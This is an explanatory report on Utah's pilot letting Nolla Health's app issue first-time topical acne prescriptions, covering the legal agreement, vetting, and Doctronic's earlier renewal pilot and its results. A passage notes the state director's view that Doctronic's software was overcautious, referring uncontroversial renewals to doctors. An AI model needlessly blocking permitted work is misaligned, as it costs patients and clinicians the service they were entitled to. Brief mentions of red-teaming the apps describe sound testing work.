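# Utah's approval of Nolla Health's AI to write first-time acne prescriptions

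## What Utah approved and the background needed to follow it

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets software write a patient's first prescription for an acne treatment. The software, from the New York company Nolla Health, runs in a phone app called Nolla Derm. Patients scan their faces and answer questions about their health, and the software grades the acne and selects a cream, gel or other topical drug from a short fixed list. Only Utah adults with mild to moderate acne may take part. Physicians check every prescription at the start and a smaller share later if the pilot meets set targets. Nolla calls it the first pilot in which a US state regulator has let AI issue initial prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

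Utah's Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. The Office negotiates and supervises AI pilots. The department's Division of Professional Licensing (the Division) licenses physicians and other professionals and enforces the laws on their work. Nolla Health is the trading name of Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary Magic Health Services, LLC. The business began in Norway and chose New York City for its US headquarters, according to Athletech News' *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US*. ABC News described it as a Utah company, but Nolla Health gives New York as its headquarters.

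A regulatory mitigation agreement binds these parties. It is a published, time-limited contract that sets aside or adjusts named Utah rules for one company and one product. Its text is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which governs where press accounts describe the terms differently.

Utah gave Nolla permission to run a pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) call this approval, which is reasonable shorthand. But under the agreement, the state only grants relief from rules and does not endorse or approve the way Nolla uses AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such an agreement as a decision that a particular use is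 worth studying, under supervision and for a limited time. Utah has not certified that the software is good at diagnosing acne, and the pilot is partly meant to find out whether it is.

Two headlines do not fit the pilot's opening stage, in which physicians must approve each prescription before a pharmacy receives it. Sunil's (2026) report is headlined *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, and the full headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) ends "without direct human oversight". Both come closer to describing the later stages, which Nolla may reach only with the state's written consent.

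### When the pilot began

Nolla announced the approval on Monday 5 October 2026. A photograph with KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) shows Zach Boyd, the Office's director, speaking at a news conference the same day. The state presented Nolla's pilot together with several others. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists acne care alongside prescription renewals and postpartum physical therapy.

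The agreement's twelve months start once Nolla has made the software available to customers and given the Office written notice that it has done so. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the pilot began on Monday 5 October, the day of the announcement.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a report for cancer specialists in ASCO AI in Oncology, gives a different launch date, September 2026, and an end date of 5 October 2027. These dates don't fit the agreement's twelve-month term, which would end in September 2027 if it began in September 2026. Counting back twelve months from the reported end date gives a start on or about 5 October 2026, which is the better date because it also matches KSL.

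The parties may have signed in September, but this is a guess. All of them had to sign on or before the day the pilot began, and the agreement sets no minimum time between signing and the start. The signing date matters little for patients because the twelve months begin only once the product is in use and the Office knows it.

### First prescriptions and refills

A prescription is an order telling a pharmacist to supply a particular drug to a particular patient, with the strength, amount and directions for use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, decides which drugs need a prescription, and states decide who may write one. In Utah, physicians may, as may other professionals such as physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and dentists, within the limits of their licenses. Practicing medicine ordinarily requires a state license, as KSL reported. Software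 has no such license, and the Office maintains that its agreements do not give AI companies one either. Nolla's product therefore needed a special arrangement before it could do anything that resembles prescribing.

In a pilot with the startup Doctronic, Utah had already let AI renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, but a human doctor had to write the initial prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also rules out changes to a patient's treatment plan. The Office calls this kind of arrangement a "refill pilot". Nolla's is a "care pathway pilot", in which software assesses a new complaint and chooses a treatment within a fixed protocol.

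Before writing a first acne prescription for a patient with red bumps across the cheeks and chin, a prescriber has to work out whether the bumps are acne at all. Rosacea, a long-term inflammatory condition of the face, can produce very similar bumps, and the stronger acne creams can irritate it. Yeast in the hair follicles can also cause bumps that look like acne, and antibiotics may make that condition worse. If the patient does have acne, the prescriber still has to judge how bad it is, ask about pregnancy, allergies, past illnesses and other medicines, choose a drug and a strength, and explain how to use it and when to come back.

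For a refill, nearly all of that work is already done. Another clinician has made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has been taking it. A refill requires checking only that this is the right patient and the right drug, and that nothing has changed to make continuing unwise. That can be a serious question, for example if the patient is newly pregnant or has started a medicine that interacts with the old one, but it is narrower than deciding on a first prescription. A mistaken first diagnosis can also persist through later refills if nobody reviews it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agrees that starting a treatment "carries higher clinical responsibility" than continuing one, so it puts care pathway pilots under closer scrutiny and tighter limits.

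A mistaken refill can do more harm than a mistaken first prescription, even though a refill takes less judgment. Doctronic's refill pilot includes blood pressure and diabetes medicines, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and a bad decision about one of those could do far more damage than an unnecessary prescription for acne cream. Utah has let Nolla's software attempt the harder judgment, but has limited the potential harm by restricting the drugs and the patients.

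### Mild, moderate and severe acne

Acne begins when oil and dead skin cells plug a hair follicle. Bacteria that normally live on the skin multiply behind the plug, and the surrounding tissue becomes inflamed. A plug with little inflammation is a comedone, or a blackhead or whitehead in everyday terms. More inflammation produces papules, which are small red bumps, and pustules, which contain pus. Deeper inflammation produces nodules, which are large, firm, often painful lumps and the most likely to leave scars.

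Doctors grade acne in several ways. Clinical trials commonly use the Investigator Global Assessment, in which a clinician looks at the whole face and gives a single score, usually from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). The exact wording varies, but broadly, mild acne (2) means some comedones and no more than a few papules or pustules. Moderate acne (3) means many comedones, more inflamed bumps and perhaps one small nodule. Severe acne (4) means many comedones and inflamed bumps, with more nodules than in moderate acne. Severe acne with nodules and cyst-like lumps is also called "nodulocystic".

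According to the Office, the system must block patients with severe or nodulocystic acne, defined as a score above 3.5 on this scale, or escalate them to a licensed clinician. The ordinary version of the scale uses only whole numbers, so the cutoff presumably reflects the software's own scoring. TechSpot, relaying a Bloomberg report, described the software's score as a number on a range from clear skin to severe acne.

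The limit matters because under-treating acne can also cause harm. Severe acne often needs more than a cream, and scars can last for life. Topical drugs commonly take two or three months to reach their full effect, so a patient whose acne the software grades too low could lose that time while new scars form. As a safeguard, patients in the pilot check in weekly, and Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that those who do not get the results they want move up to one of the company's clinicians.

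In addition to screening for severity, the system must stop or escalate the case if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has organ impairment or a known reason to avoid one of the drugs. A complicated medical history may therefore make someone a poor fit for the pilot even if their acne is mild.

### The topical drugs

Topical acne drugs differ mainly in which part of the process they act on. The table lists the main classes in general use, including some available without a prescription.

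| Class | What it does | How US patients get it |
|---|---|---|
| Benzoyl peroxide | Kills acne bacteria and helps a little with plugs | Without a prescription in common strengths |
| Retinoids (adapalene, tretinoin, tazarotene) | Keep dead cells from plugging follicles and reduce inflammation | Adapalene 0.1% gel without a prescription; tretinoin and tazarotene only with one |
| Topical antibiotics (clindamycin, erythromycin) | Reduce bacteria and inflammation | Prescription |
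| Azelaic acid | Acts on plugs, bacteria and inflammation, and can fade the dark marks that acne leaves | Prescription at the higher strengths; weaker products without one |
| Salicylic acid | Loosens the plugs | Without a prescription in common strengths |

Treatment often combines classes of drug. For instance, using a retinoid at night and benzoyl peroxide in the morning treats both plugged pores and bacteria. Clindamycin works best with benzoyl peroxide, because bacteria can become resistant to the antibiotic when patients use it alone.

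A formulary is the closed list of drugs that a pilot's software may prescribe. Nolla's has eight treatments, according to TechSpot, and the Office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples. The pilot is therefore partly about access to drugs closely related to ones already sold without a prescription. The nearest comparison is adapalene 0.1% gel, which the FDA made available without a prescription in 2016, after studies of whether consumers could understand the label and tell if the product suited them. That change let patients choose the drug for themselves, whereas Utah still requires a prescription for tretinoin and has changed how the prescribing decision is made.

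Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, said that the adverse effects of the eight treatments are limited to irritation or dryness where the patient applies them, TechSpot reported. That is about right for the common effects, but it leaves out a rare and serious one. Very little of a topical drug usually reaches the bloodstream, and irritation tends to settle when the patient uses less or stops. However, US labeling for topical clindamycin carries a warning about severe colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, and lists a history of certain bowel diseases as a reason not to use it. This is a good reason to take a medical history before prescribing, since a photograph of the face will not show whether a patient has had bowel disease.

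### Why the pilot leaves out pills

The software may not prescribe any oral drug that acts throughout the body, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin (formerly sold as Accutane). Isotretinoin is the most effective drug for severe acne and also the clearest case for keeping a doctor involved. It can cause severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy, so US patients can get it only through a restricted federal program that requires pregnancy testing for those who could become pregnant. Doctors also commonly order blood tests to check liver function and fat levels, and watch for mood changes.

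Other acne pills carry smaller risks. Oral antibiotics such as doxycycline can upset the stomach and make skin burn more easily in the sun, and heavy use promotes antibiotic resistance. Birth control pills that combine estrogen and a progestin raise the risk of blood clots. Spironolactone, which blocks the hormones that drive oil production, can raise potassium in the blood and is unsuitable during pregnancy. To prescribe any of these, the prescriber needs to know a good deal about the patient besides their skin.

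The exclusion follows the Office's general rule for clinical pilots, which is that the state becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer gets worse or harder to reverse. Nolla gives a similar reason for starting with acne. Fadul told KSL that topical prescriptions treat acne quite well, and that cases needing any other kind of medicine go to his team.

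## How a state agreement can let software prescribe

State agencies ordinarily cannot excuse a single company from the laws they enforce. Utah's Office can, if the responsible agency agrees, because the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) gave it that power. The Legislature passed the act, Title 13, Chapter 72 of the Utah Code, as S.B. 149 and revised it in 2026. The act created both the Office and the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program, a regulatory sandbox in which companies test products under supervision and relaxed rules.

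A company in the program may apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which lets it use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" that use. The agreement can give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, reduce its fines, or set other terms suited to the product. Nolla has this kind of agreement. A joint interpretation agreement is weaker and only clarifies how an existing law applies.

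The first agreement, signed in December 2024, gave modest relief to ElizaChat. The company was developing an app that schools could offer teenagers to help them manage emotions, improve relationships and set goals, according to the state's announcement in TechBuzz News (2024). Conversations on the app could drift into therapy, for which Utah requires a license. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a 30-day period in which the company could correct such lapses. Another early agreement went to Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose specific dental conditions, as National Law Review reported. Nolla needed more relief than ElizaChat because its product is designed to do licensed work, which ElizaChat's app might do only by accident.

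### Who qualifies and what an agreement must contain

An applicant must show the Office that it has the technical skill to run its product responsibly, enough money to meet its obligations during the test, and a workable plan to monitor and reduce the risks. The test's size and length must also suit those risks. Finally, the act requires potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks. The Office's own summary, *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, describes a stricter standard, under which a company must satisfy the Office that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. The act's looser standard makes sense for a pilot meant to find out whether software can diagnose acne, since nobody could prove the benefit beforehand, but it also makes admission to the program weak evidence that a product works.

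Each agreement must specify the limits on the company's use of its AI, the safeguards, the relief granted, what the company must disclose to consumers, and what it must report so that the Office can audit it. The duties to disclose and report are new. The older list, as FindLaw reproduces it, included only limits, safeguards and relief before the Utah Legislature amended it in 2026 through H.B. 320.

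The revision also dropped the requirement that agreements limit the number and types of users and the places where they can use a product. An agreement now "may include" such limits, though the Office's public summary still presents them as compulsory. Nolla's pilot restricts who can take part, but the act does not require the Office to cap how many people the software treats.

### Why the licensing agency must sign

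The Office must enter each relief agreement jointly with the head of the relevant agency, who for a medical product is the director of the Division. A promise of leniency from the Office would give Nolla little protection if the Division could still pursue the company for unlicensed practice under Title 58, the part of the Utah Code on licensed occupations.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that this requirement gives the Division a veto over every new clinical pilot. The veto is strongest before the agreement is signed, because once a pilot is running, the act lets the Office decide whether to extend or end it and does not mention the agency that co-signed. An individual agreement could still give others a say in those decisions.

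### Time limits and termination

A first test period may last up to 12 months. The Office may grant two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years, and the company must request an extension at least 30 days before the period ends. If Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026, the company has until early September 2027 to request its first extension, and the relief could last until October 2029. The older rule, which Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026) preserves, allowed only one extension.

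The 2026 revision also changed what the limit applies to. The old rule limited how long an agreement could be in force, and in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) the twelve months ran from signing. The current rule limits the "demonstration period", the time the relief is in effect. Nolla's agreement fits the newer rule because its twelve months begin at launch, so a delay between signing and launch doesn't shorten the company's test period.

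The Office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. The company gains no property right by taking part. Nolla therefore has much less protection than a physician, whose license a state generally can't revoke without showing cause and offering a hearing. A company that breaks the law or its agreement risks immediate removal from the program and the usual civil and criminal penalties.

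### What the agreement gives Nolla

Both legal entities that trade as Nolla are parties to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing*. They share its protections and obligations, so the state does not have to work out which of them owes a particular duty.

The relief covers Nolla's service "solely as outlined in the Proposal", meaning the company's final application and safety protocol, which the parties attached as Schedule B. If Nolla began treating rosacea, for example, the agreement would not protect it from the ordinary licensing rules.

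Nolla must obey every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify, including laws that change during the pilot. If a change undermines part of the agreement, the Office may require the parties to amend it, and the existing terms continue until they do. If they cannot agree on new terms, the agreement ends on the day the new law takes effect or the day the parties accept that no amendment is possible, whichever is later, so the relief could continue for a while after the law changes.

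Either Nolla or the Office's director may seek a change to the proposal, but every party must sign it, so Nolla cannot drop a safeguard on its own and the Office cannot add one to the protocol over Nolla's objection. The Office still has a great deal of leverage because it can end the pilot whenever it likes.

Under another clause, Nolla's general obligations, which include following the safeguards and protecting users' data, apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". On a plain reading, the Office could excuse Nolla from one of these obligations without the Division's signature. It could not change the protocol that way, because a separate section binds Nolla to the protocol and requires all the signatures for a change.

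Because Utah refuses to endorse the product, Nolla's advertising and media statements may not imply that the state endorses the company or its technology. Nolla may still publicize the pilot and state facts about it.

### Which rules the agreement relaxes

The agreement's section on the scope of relief leaves the details to Schedule A. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, such a schedule may include exemptions from statutes, caps on penalties, time to correct violations, and safe harbors, which protect a company from state enforcement as long as it follows the negotiated terms.

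According to the Office's FAQ, the relief for Nolla covers only Utah's professional practice laws and administrative rules, and only enforcement by state agencies. The FAQ does not name the sections involved, so anyone who needs the exact list has to consult the schedule. Judging from general licensing law, two sections are candidates.

One is the ban on practicing medicine without a license. Dinsmore called this the main legal concern about Doctronic's refill software, which makes clinical judgments and prescribes. The concern is stronger for Nolla's software, which also diagnoses the patient.

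The other candidate is a provision of Utah Code that treats it as unprofessional conduct for physicians to prescribe without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify reasons to avoid the treatment. A physician who examines Nolla's scan and questionnaire before approving a prescription can plausibly meet that standard. In the later stages of the pilot, however, the physician would check the prescription after it has gone out in a physician's name. The state would then have to relax the rule unless the software's questions count as the physician's own information-gathering.

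The Office says the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched", which favors the first reading. But it is hard to be confident in that reading, because the Office is describing clinical agreements in general and does not explain how the standard works when no physician has yet seen the case.

### From first conversation to signature

The Office's published process for healthcare products has eight steps:

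1. The Office and the company have an informal conversation. Either may make the first approach.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages.
3. The two meet to discuss it, and the Office brings in representatives of the relevant agencies.
4. The company submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages. The Office reviews it first and then sends it to outside reviewers.
5. The Office and the company discuss the findings, and the Office may ask for revisions.
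6. The company demonstrates the product and hands over its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy.
7. The two sides negotiate the agreement and its schedules.
8. The parties sign.

The applicant starts with a short proposal that follows the questions in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. In it, the applicant names the Utah statutes that cause "friction" for its product and describes the relief it wants. It also outlines the stages of the pilot, the benchmarks for moving between them, and how it would return to an earlier stage if performance fell or patients were harmed.

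The extended proposal describes the product's clinical scope, development, technical basis and plans for managing risk. The Office assesses it against a published list of questions but does not require a satisfactory answer to every one. It generally accepts a concrete commitment to build a safeguard later, where it considers that appropriate. This is practical for a company still developing its product, but reviewers may be assessing a planned safeguard that nobody can test yet.

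Once the Office considers the extended proposal good enough to share, it goes to outside reviewers with clinical, technical or public health experience. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* invites health professionals to review proposals without pay, whether or not they hold a Utah license. The Office tries to match them to proposals in their specialty and asks for comments in about a week, according to TechBuzz News. A week is not long for an unpaid clinician to read 50 pages about an unfamiliar product, particularly if the clinical evidence is in the appendices.

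The Office also has a standing group of advisers. The undated slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* name twelve of them, including researchers from the University of Utah and Stanford, a pediatric emergency physician, a state legislator and a partner at SpringTide Ventures. None of their titles mentions dermatology. A dermatologist may well have read Nolla's proposal, since the list is incomplete and the Office also uses separate specialist reviewers, but the published names don't confirm it.

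Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division on physicians, complained that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterward (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In 2026, after the complaint, the Board set up an AI Working Group that meets regularly with the Office to discuss proposals and suggest experts. The workload could be heavy, since the Office asks the Board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

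During the product demonstration, the Office's staff can work through the app as a patient would and "red-team" it, or deliberately try to make it fail. With an acne app, a tester might upload a photograph of rosacea or give contradictory answers about pregnancy. For products that deal directly with consumers or use generative AI, the Office prefers a test version that its reviewers can explore at their own pace. A company whose product uses generative AI must also supply a list of the cases it used in its own red-teaming.

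Applicants must revise their proposals in response to comments from the clinical reviewers, the Working Group and the Division. The revisions can affect which patients are eligible, which drugs the software may prescribe, and when it must hand a case to a clinician. Most applicants go through several rounds of revision, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

### What the Office has disclosed about vetting Nolla

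In its public answers on care pathway pilots, the Office says it vetted these proposals through an initial review of scope and risk, an assessment by independent clinicians and the advisory network, a presentation to the Working Group, and required revisions. Its account implies that Nolla's proposal went through outside clinical review and reached the Working Group.

But the account repeats almost word for word the Office's general description of how it vets clinical proposals. It gives no dates, reviewers, findings or changes specific to Nolla, so readers cannot tell whether reviewers asked for minor corrections or forced the company to abandon part of its plan.

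The agreement is better evidence for the formal steps. It records that Nolla applied, makes the company's final proposal part of the contract, and requires all parties to sign by launch. It also requires Nolla to submit its user terms for review before launch. The Office did not mention a product demonstration or red-teaming in its answers on care pathway pilots. Both are part of its standard process, so they probably took place, but that inference does not show how the app performed.

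The Office now also requires approved third parties to vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. Stevens reported that the state presented outside evaluators alongside the new pilots on 5 October 2026. The Office says the requirement applies "moving forward", which suggests that Nolla's proposal did not have to pass this vetting before approval.

### One office with two jobs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists "innovation-enabling regulatory relief" as part of its mission, and it has also committed to protecting the public. An office that invites companies in, helps them get relief from regulations and needs successful pilots to justify its program may overestimate how safe those pilots are, even if everyone involved is honest and has no financial stake.

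Some of the state's statements support the worry. When the Office opened, StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* described a program to help AI companies overcome regulatory burdens while protecting the public from harm. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, described its work similarly in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's news release on the first prescribing pilot was titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

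Three months later, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce assured the Medical Licensing Board that the state and the department "do not promote any private company". That assurance is hard to reconcile with the news release. The department's denial that the state has any interest in the companies' finances is more persuasive, but it answers a narrower objection.

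The Legislature has made the program's stated purpose slightly more cautious. The older text in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2026) included the aim to "encourage development" of AI in Utah, while the current act refers to "responsible deployment". In both versions, the program's purpose includes studying AI's risks and encouraging companies to bring AI to Utah.

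The concern is greater because Nolla wrote the protocol. It knows its product better than the state does, and a first draft usually shapes the discussion that follows. The Office replies that a company may propose benchmarks but cannot set them, because the Office and the regulating agency must approve them with advice from clinicians. Drug makers also normally write the protocols for their own trials, but a trial cannot start until an ethics committee approves it, whereas Utah's outside reviewers and the Working Group can only advise.

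This leaves the Division as the only part of the state government, besides the Office, that can stop a proposal. Its veto is a meaningful check because the Division enforces the rules and would have to deal with the consequences of relaxing them badly. But the Division and the Office belong to the same department and answer to the same executive director, so a veto held by a separate health department would be more reassuring.

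Publication helps more because it lets people outside the department check its judgment. The Office posts each agreement with its schedules, so a physician or journalist can compare what the company promised with what it does. Companies can ask the Office to withhold trade secrets and commercially sensitive information. The Office also keeps reviewers' identities confidential and, according to its *Contact Us* page, treats application materials as protected records. Outsiders can therefore read the final protocol, but they would struggle to find out whether the Office had overruled a reviewer's warning. They would need that information most to judge whether the Office's two roles conflict in practice.

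Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised a related objection in a letter to the Office in May, warning that temporary oversight can quickly give way to autonomous decisions with less involvement from physicians. The letter cited work by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is on the Office's partial list of advisers. Her presence on the list does not show what she advised or whether the Office followed her advice.

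The Office's role may soon grow. On 24 November 2026 it posted draft legislation prepared with Representative Dave Shallenberger, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft would let AI take clinical action before a clinician's review only under a mitigation agreement. Checking a sample of decisions, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review, so the later stages of Nolla's pilot would need an agreement. The draft would also bar agreements from waiving malpractice liability.

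These rules are probably stricter than those someone who only wanted to promote the industry would write. They would also let the Office decide which companies can offer such a product in Utah. An agreement can last only three years, so a company whose pilot went well would still need the Legislature to create a more permanent form of permission.

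## Utah's refill pilots and the other pilots added in October 2026

Utah first let AI prescribe in January 2026, nine months before it approved Nolla's acne pilot. That software, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. Its results are the best evidence so far of how AI prescribing works under Utah's program.

Renewals were a sensible place to start. Many patients have trouble getting one because of distance or cost, and clinicians who handle requests by email usually do so unpaid, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum. Many prescriptions for long-term conditions also change little over time. The Office calls these programs "refill pilots", but Doctronic's software issues renewals. Strictly speaking, a refill is a further supply that a pharmacist dispenses under a valid prescription. A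 renewal authorizes more of the drug, and ordinarily only a licensed prescriber can give one.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and directions, and matches the name on the label to the patient. It then checks Surescripts, a national network that holds records of prescriptions and pharmacy fills. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed clinician.

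The software then takes a medical history, asking what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new allergies or other changes in health. It also checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines and asks about any laboratory tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients may ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals they must see a clinician, according to the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published.

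Patients can also start the process at a pharmacy counter by scanning a code, and the service costs them $4, according to Doctronic. The company says the fee covers identity verification and the retrieval of medical records, Medical Economics (2026) reported, and patients whom the software does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician. The fee is small compared with the $39 that Doctronic listed for an ordinary video visit. But it seems to conflict with the signed agreement, in which Doctronic promised to pay for identity verification at no charge to patients. The parties may have changed that term since.

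The doctor who wrote the original prescription may never hear about the renewal. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company sends its data to Surescripts, where connected medical records systems can retrieve it, but leaves patients to tell their own doctors.

The formulary attached to the agreement has 192 entries, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the same number. Most other accounts, including Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, give 190. The entries range from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. Doctronic excludes controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections.

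The list also includes birth control pills and spironolactone. Doctors prescribe both for acne, but Nolla's software is not allowed to. Utah lets software continue these drugs for other conditions, but only in patients who already take them.

### The threshold for lighter review

Under the original agreement, a physician had to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. From then on, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

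The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the first threshold. Each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office, as before, has given its approval. The Office describes this as an update to the contract, but Medical Economics had already reported a threshold of 250 for each drug class in January 2026, so Doctronic may have planned to work this way before the contract required it.

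The Office does not explain the change, but there is a good reason for it. Under the old rule, the pilot could have advanced after 250 patients who mostly took common drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, with only a few on blood thinners. Reviewers can learn very little about safety from a few cases. As a rule of thumb, if they find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1.2% for 250 cases and 12% for 25.

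The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If these are the groups the Office means, physicians must check at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 in each class, before the whole list advances. Some classes, such as eye drops for glaucoma, may never reach 250 during the pilot, and they should not advance if hardly anyone has tested the software on them.

Doctronic must also perform well on benchmarks such as the share of the AI's renewals that physicians accept. The original agreement listed these benchmarks without passing scores, so the Office had a lot of discretion in deciding what was good enough.

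### Why Utah removed two drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has removed flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's formulary. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, especially in people who have had a heart attack. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about heart rhythm drugs, and the Office proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) to drop flecainide.

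The new threshold would not have solved this problem. Flecainide was in the cardiovascular class with about 40 other drugs, most of them far more widely used. The class could easily have reached 250 prescriptions with hardly any for flecainide.

The Office has not said why it removed butalbital, which was on the list as part of a headache pill that also contains acetaminophen and caffeine. The most likely reason is that butalbital is a barbiturate, which can cause dependence, and federal law treats some products containing it as controlled substances. The pilot excludes controlled substances because of their potential for abuse, so butalbital was an odd drug to include.

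The May memorandum also proposed new checks for drugs that would stay on the list. Before the software renewed the clot-preventing drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, patients would answer questions about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. The software could not renew short courses of steroids, and patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test on file.

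These precautions are sensible, but they undercut the memorandum's claim that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If the Office wants laboratory results before the software renews a blood thinner or chlorthalidone, the original exclusion was too narrow.

### Results from the first five months

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed the cases where its software and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk to patients as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

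This is reassuring about sudden, obvious harm but less informative about slow harm. A patient whose blood pressure gradually rises on an outdated dose may not connect the problem with a renewal, and so may never report it.

The state later released results for the first five months, which TechTarget also covered in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

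If both percentages refer to the renewals that the software recommended, the software would approve 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician would hold back six or seven of those 72, and the second would share the first's doubts about roughly two of those held back.

The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer test would also have a second physician review a sample of approved renewals, to see how often the software and the first physician had both missed something.

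Reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah slides for the Medical Board. Some of the 9% disagreement therefore probably reflects ordinary differences between physicians rather than errors by the software.

Fierce Healthcare cautioned that the sample was small. For example, if the software had recommended 100 renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 95%.

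The software did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, thinks it has been too cautious and has often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026, Associated Press). Too much caution is safer than too little, but every unnecessary referral takes up physician time that the pilot is meant to save.

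There is little evidence yet of benefits to patients. At launch, the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot would track whether patients got their drugs on time and kept taking them, along with satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. The Office and Doctronic then agreed to focus on safety first. After three months the Office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as the convenience of a service that is open all night and works in several languages.

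In early July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to move to automated refills soon. The company's formulary page advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but at least until July, this described what the agreement might allow later rather than how the service worked. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, more accurately, that doctors were still in the loop.

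It is unclear whether the pilot is still running. Doctronic and the state signed the twelve-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, so it would have ended in late October 2026 without an extension. In its public answers, the Office gives October 2026 as the end date and says it has yet to decide whether to continue the pilot. It does not announce an extension or a move to the second phase in those answers.

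### The Medical Board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 (Perrone dates it to March), 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that the state had not consulted them, and argued that every refill requires a fresh judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without it, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch.

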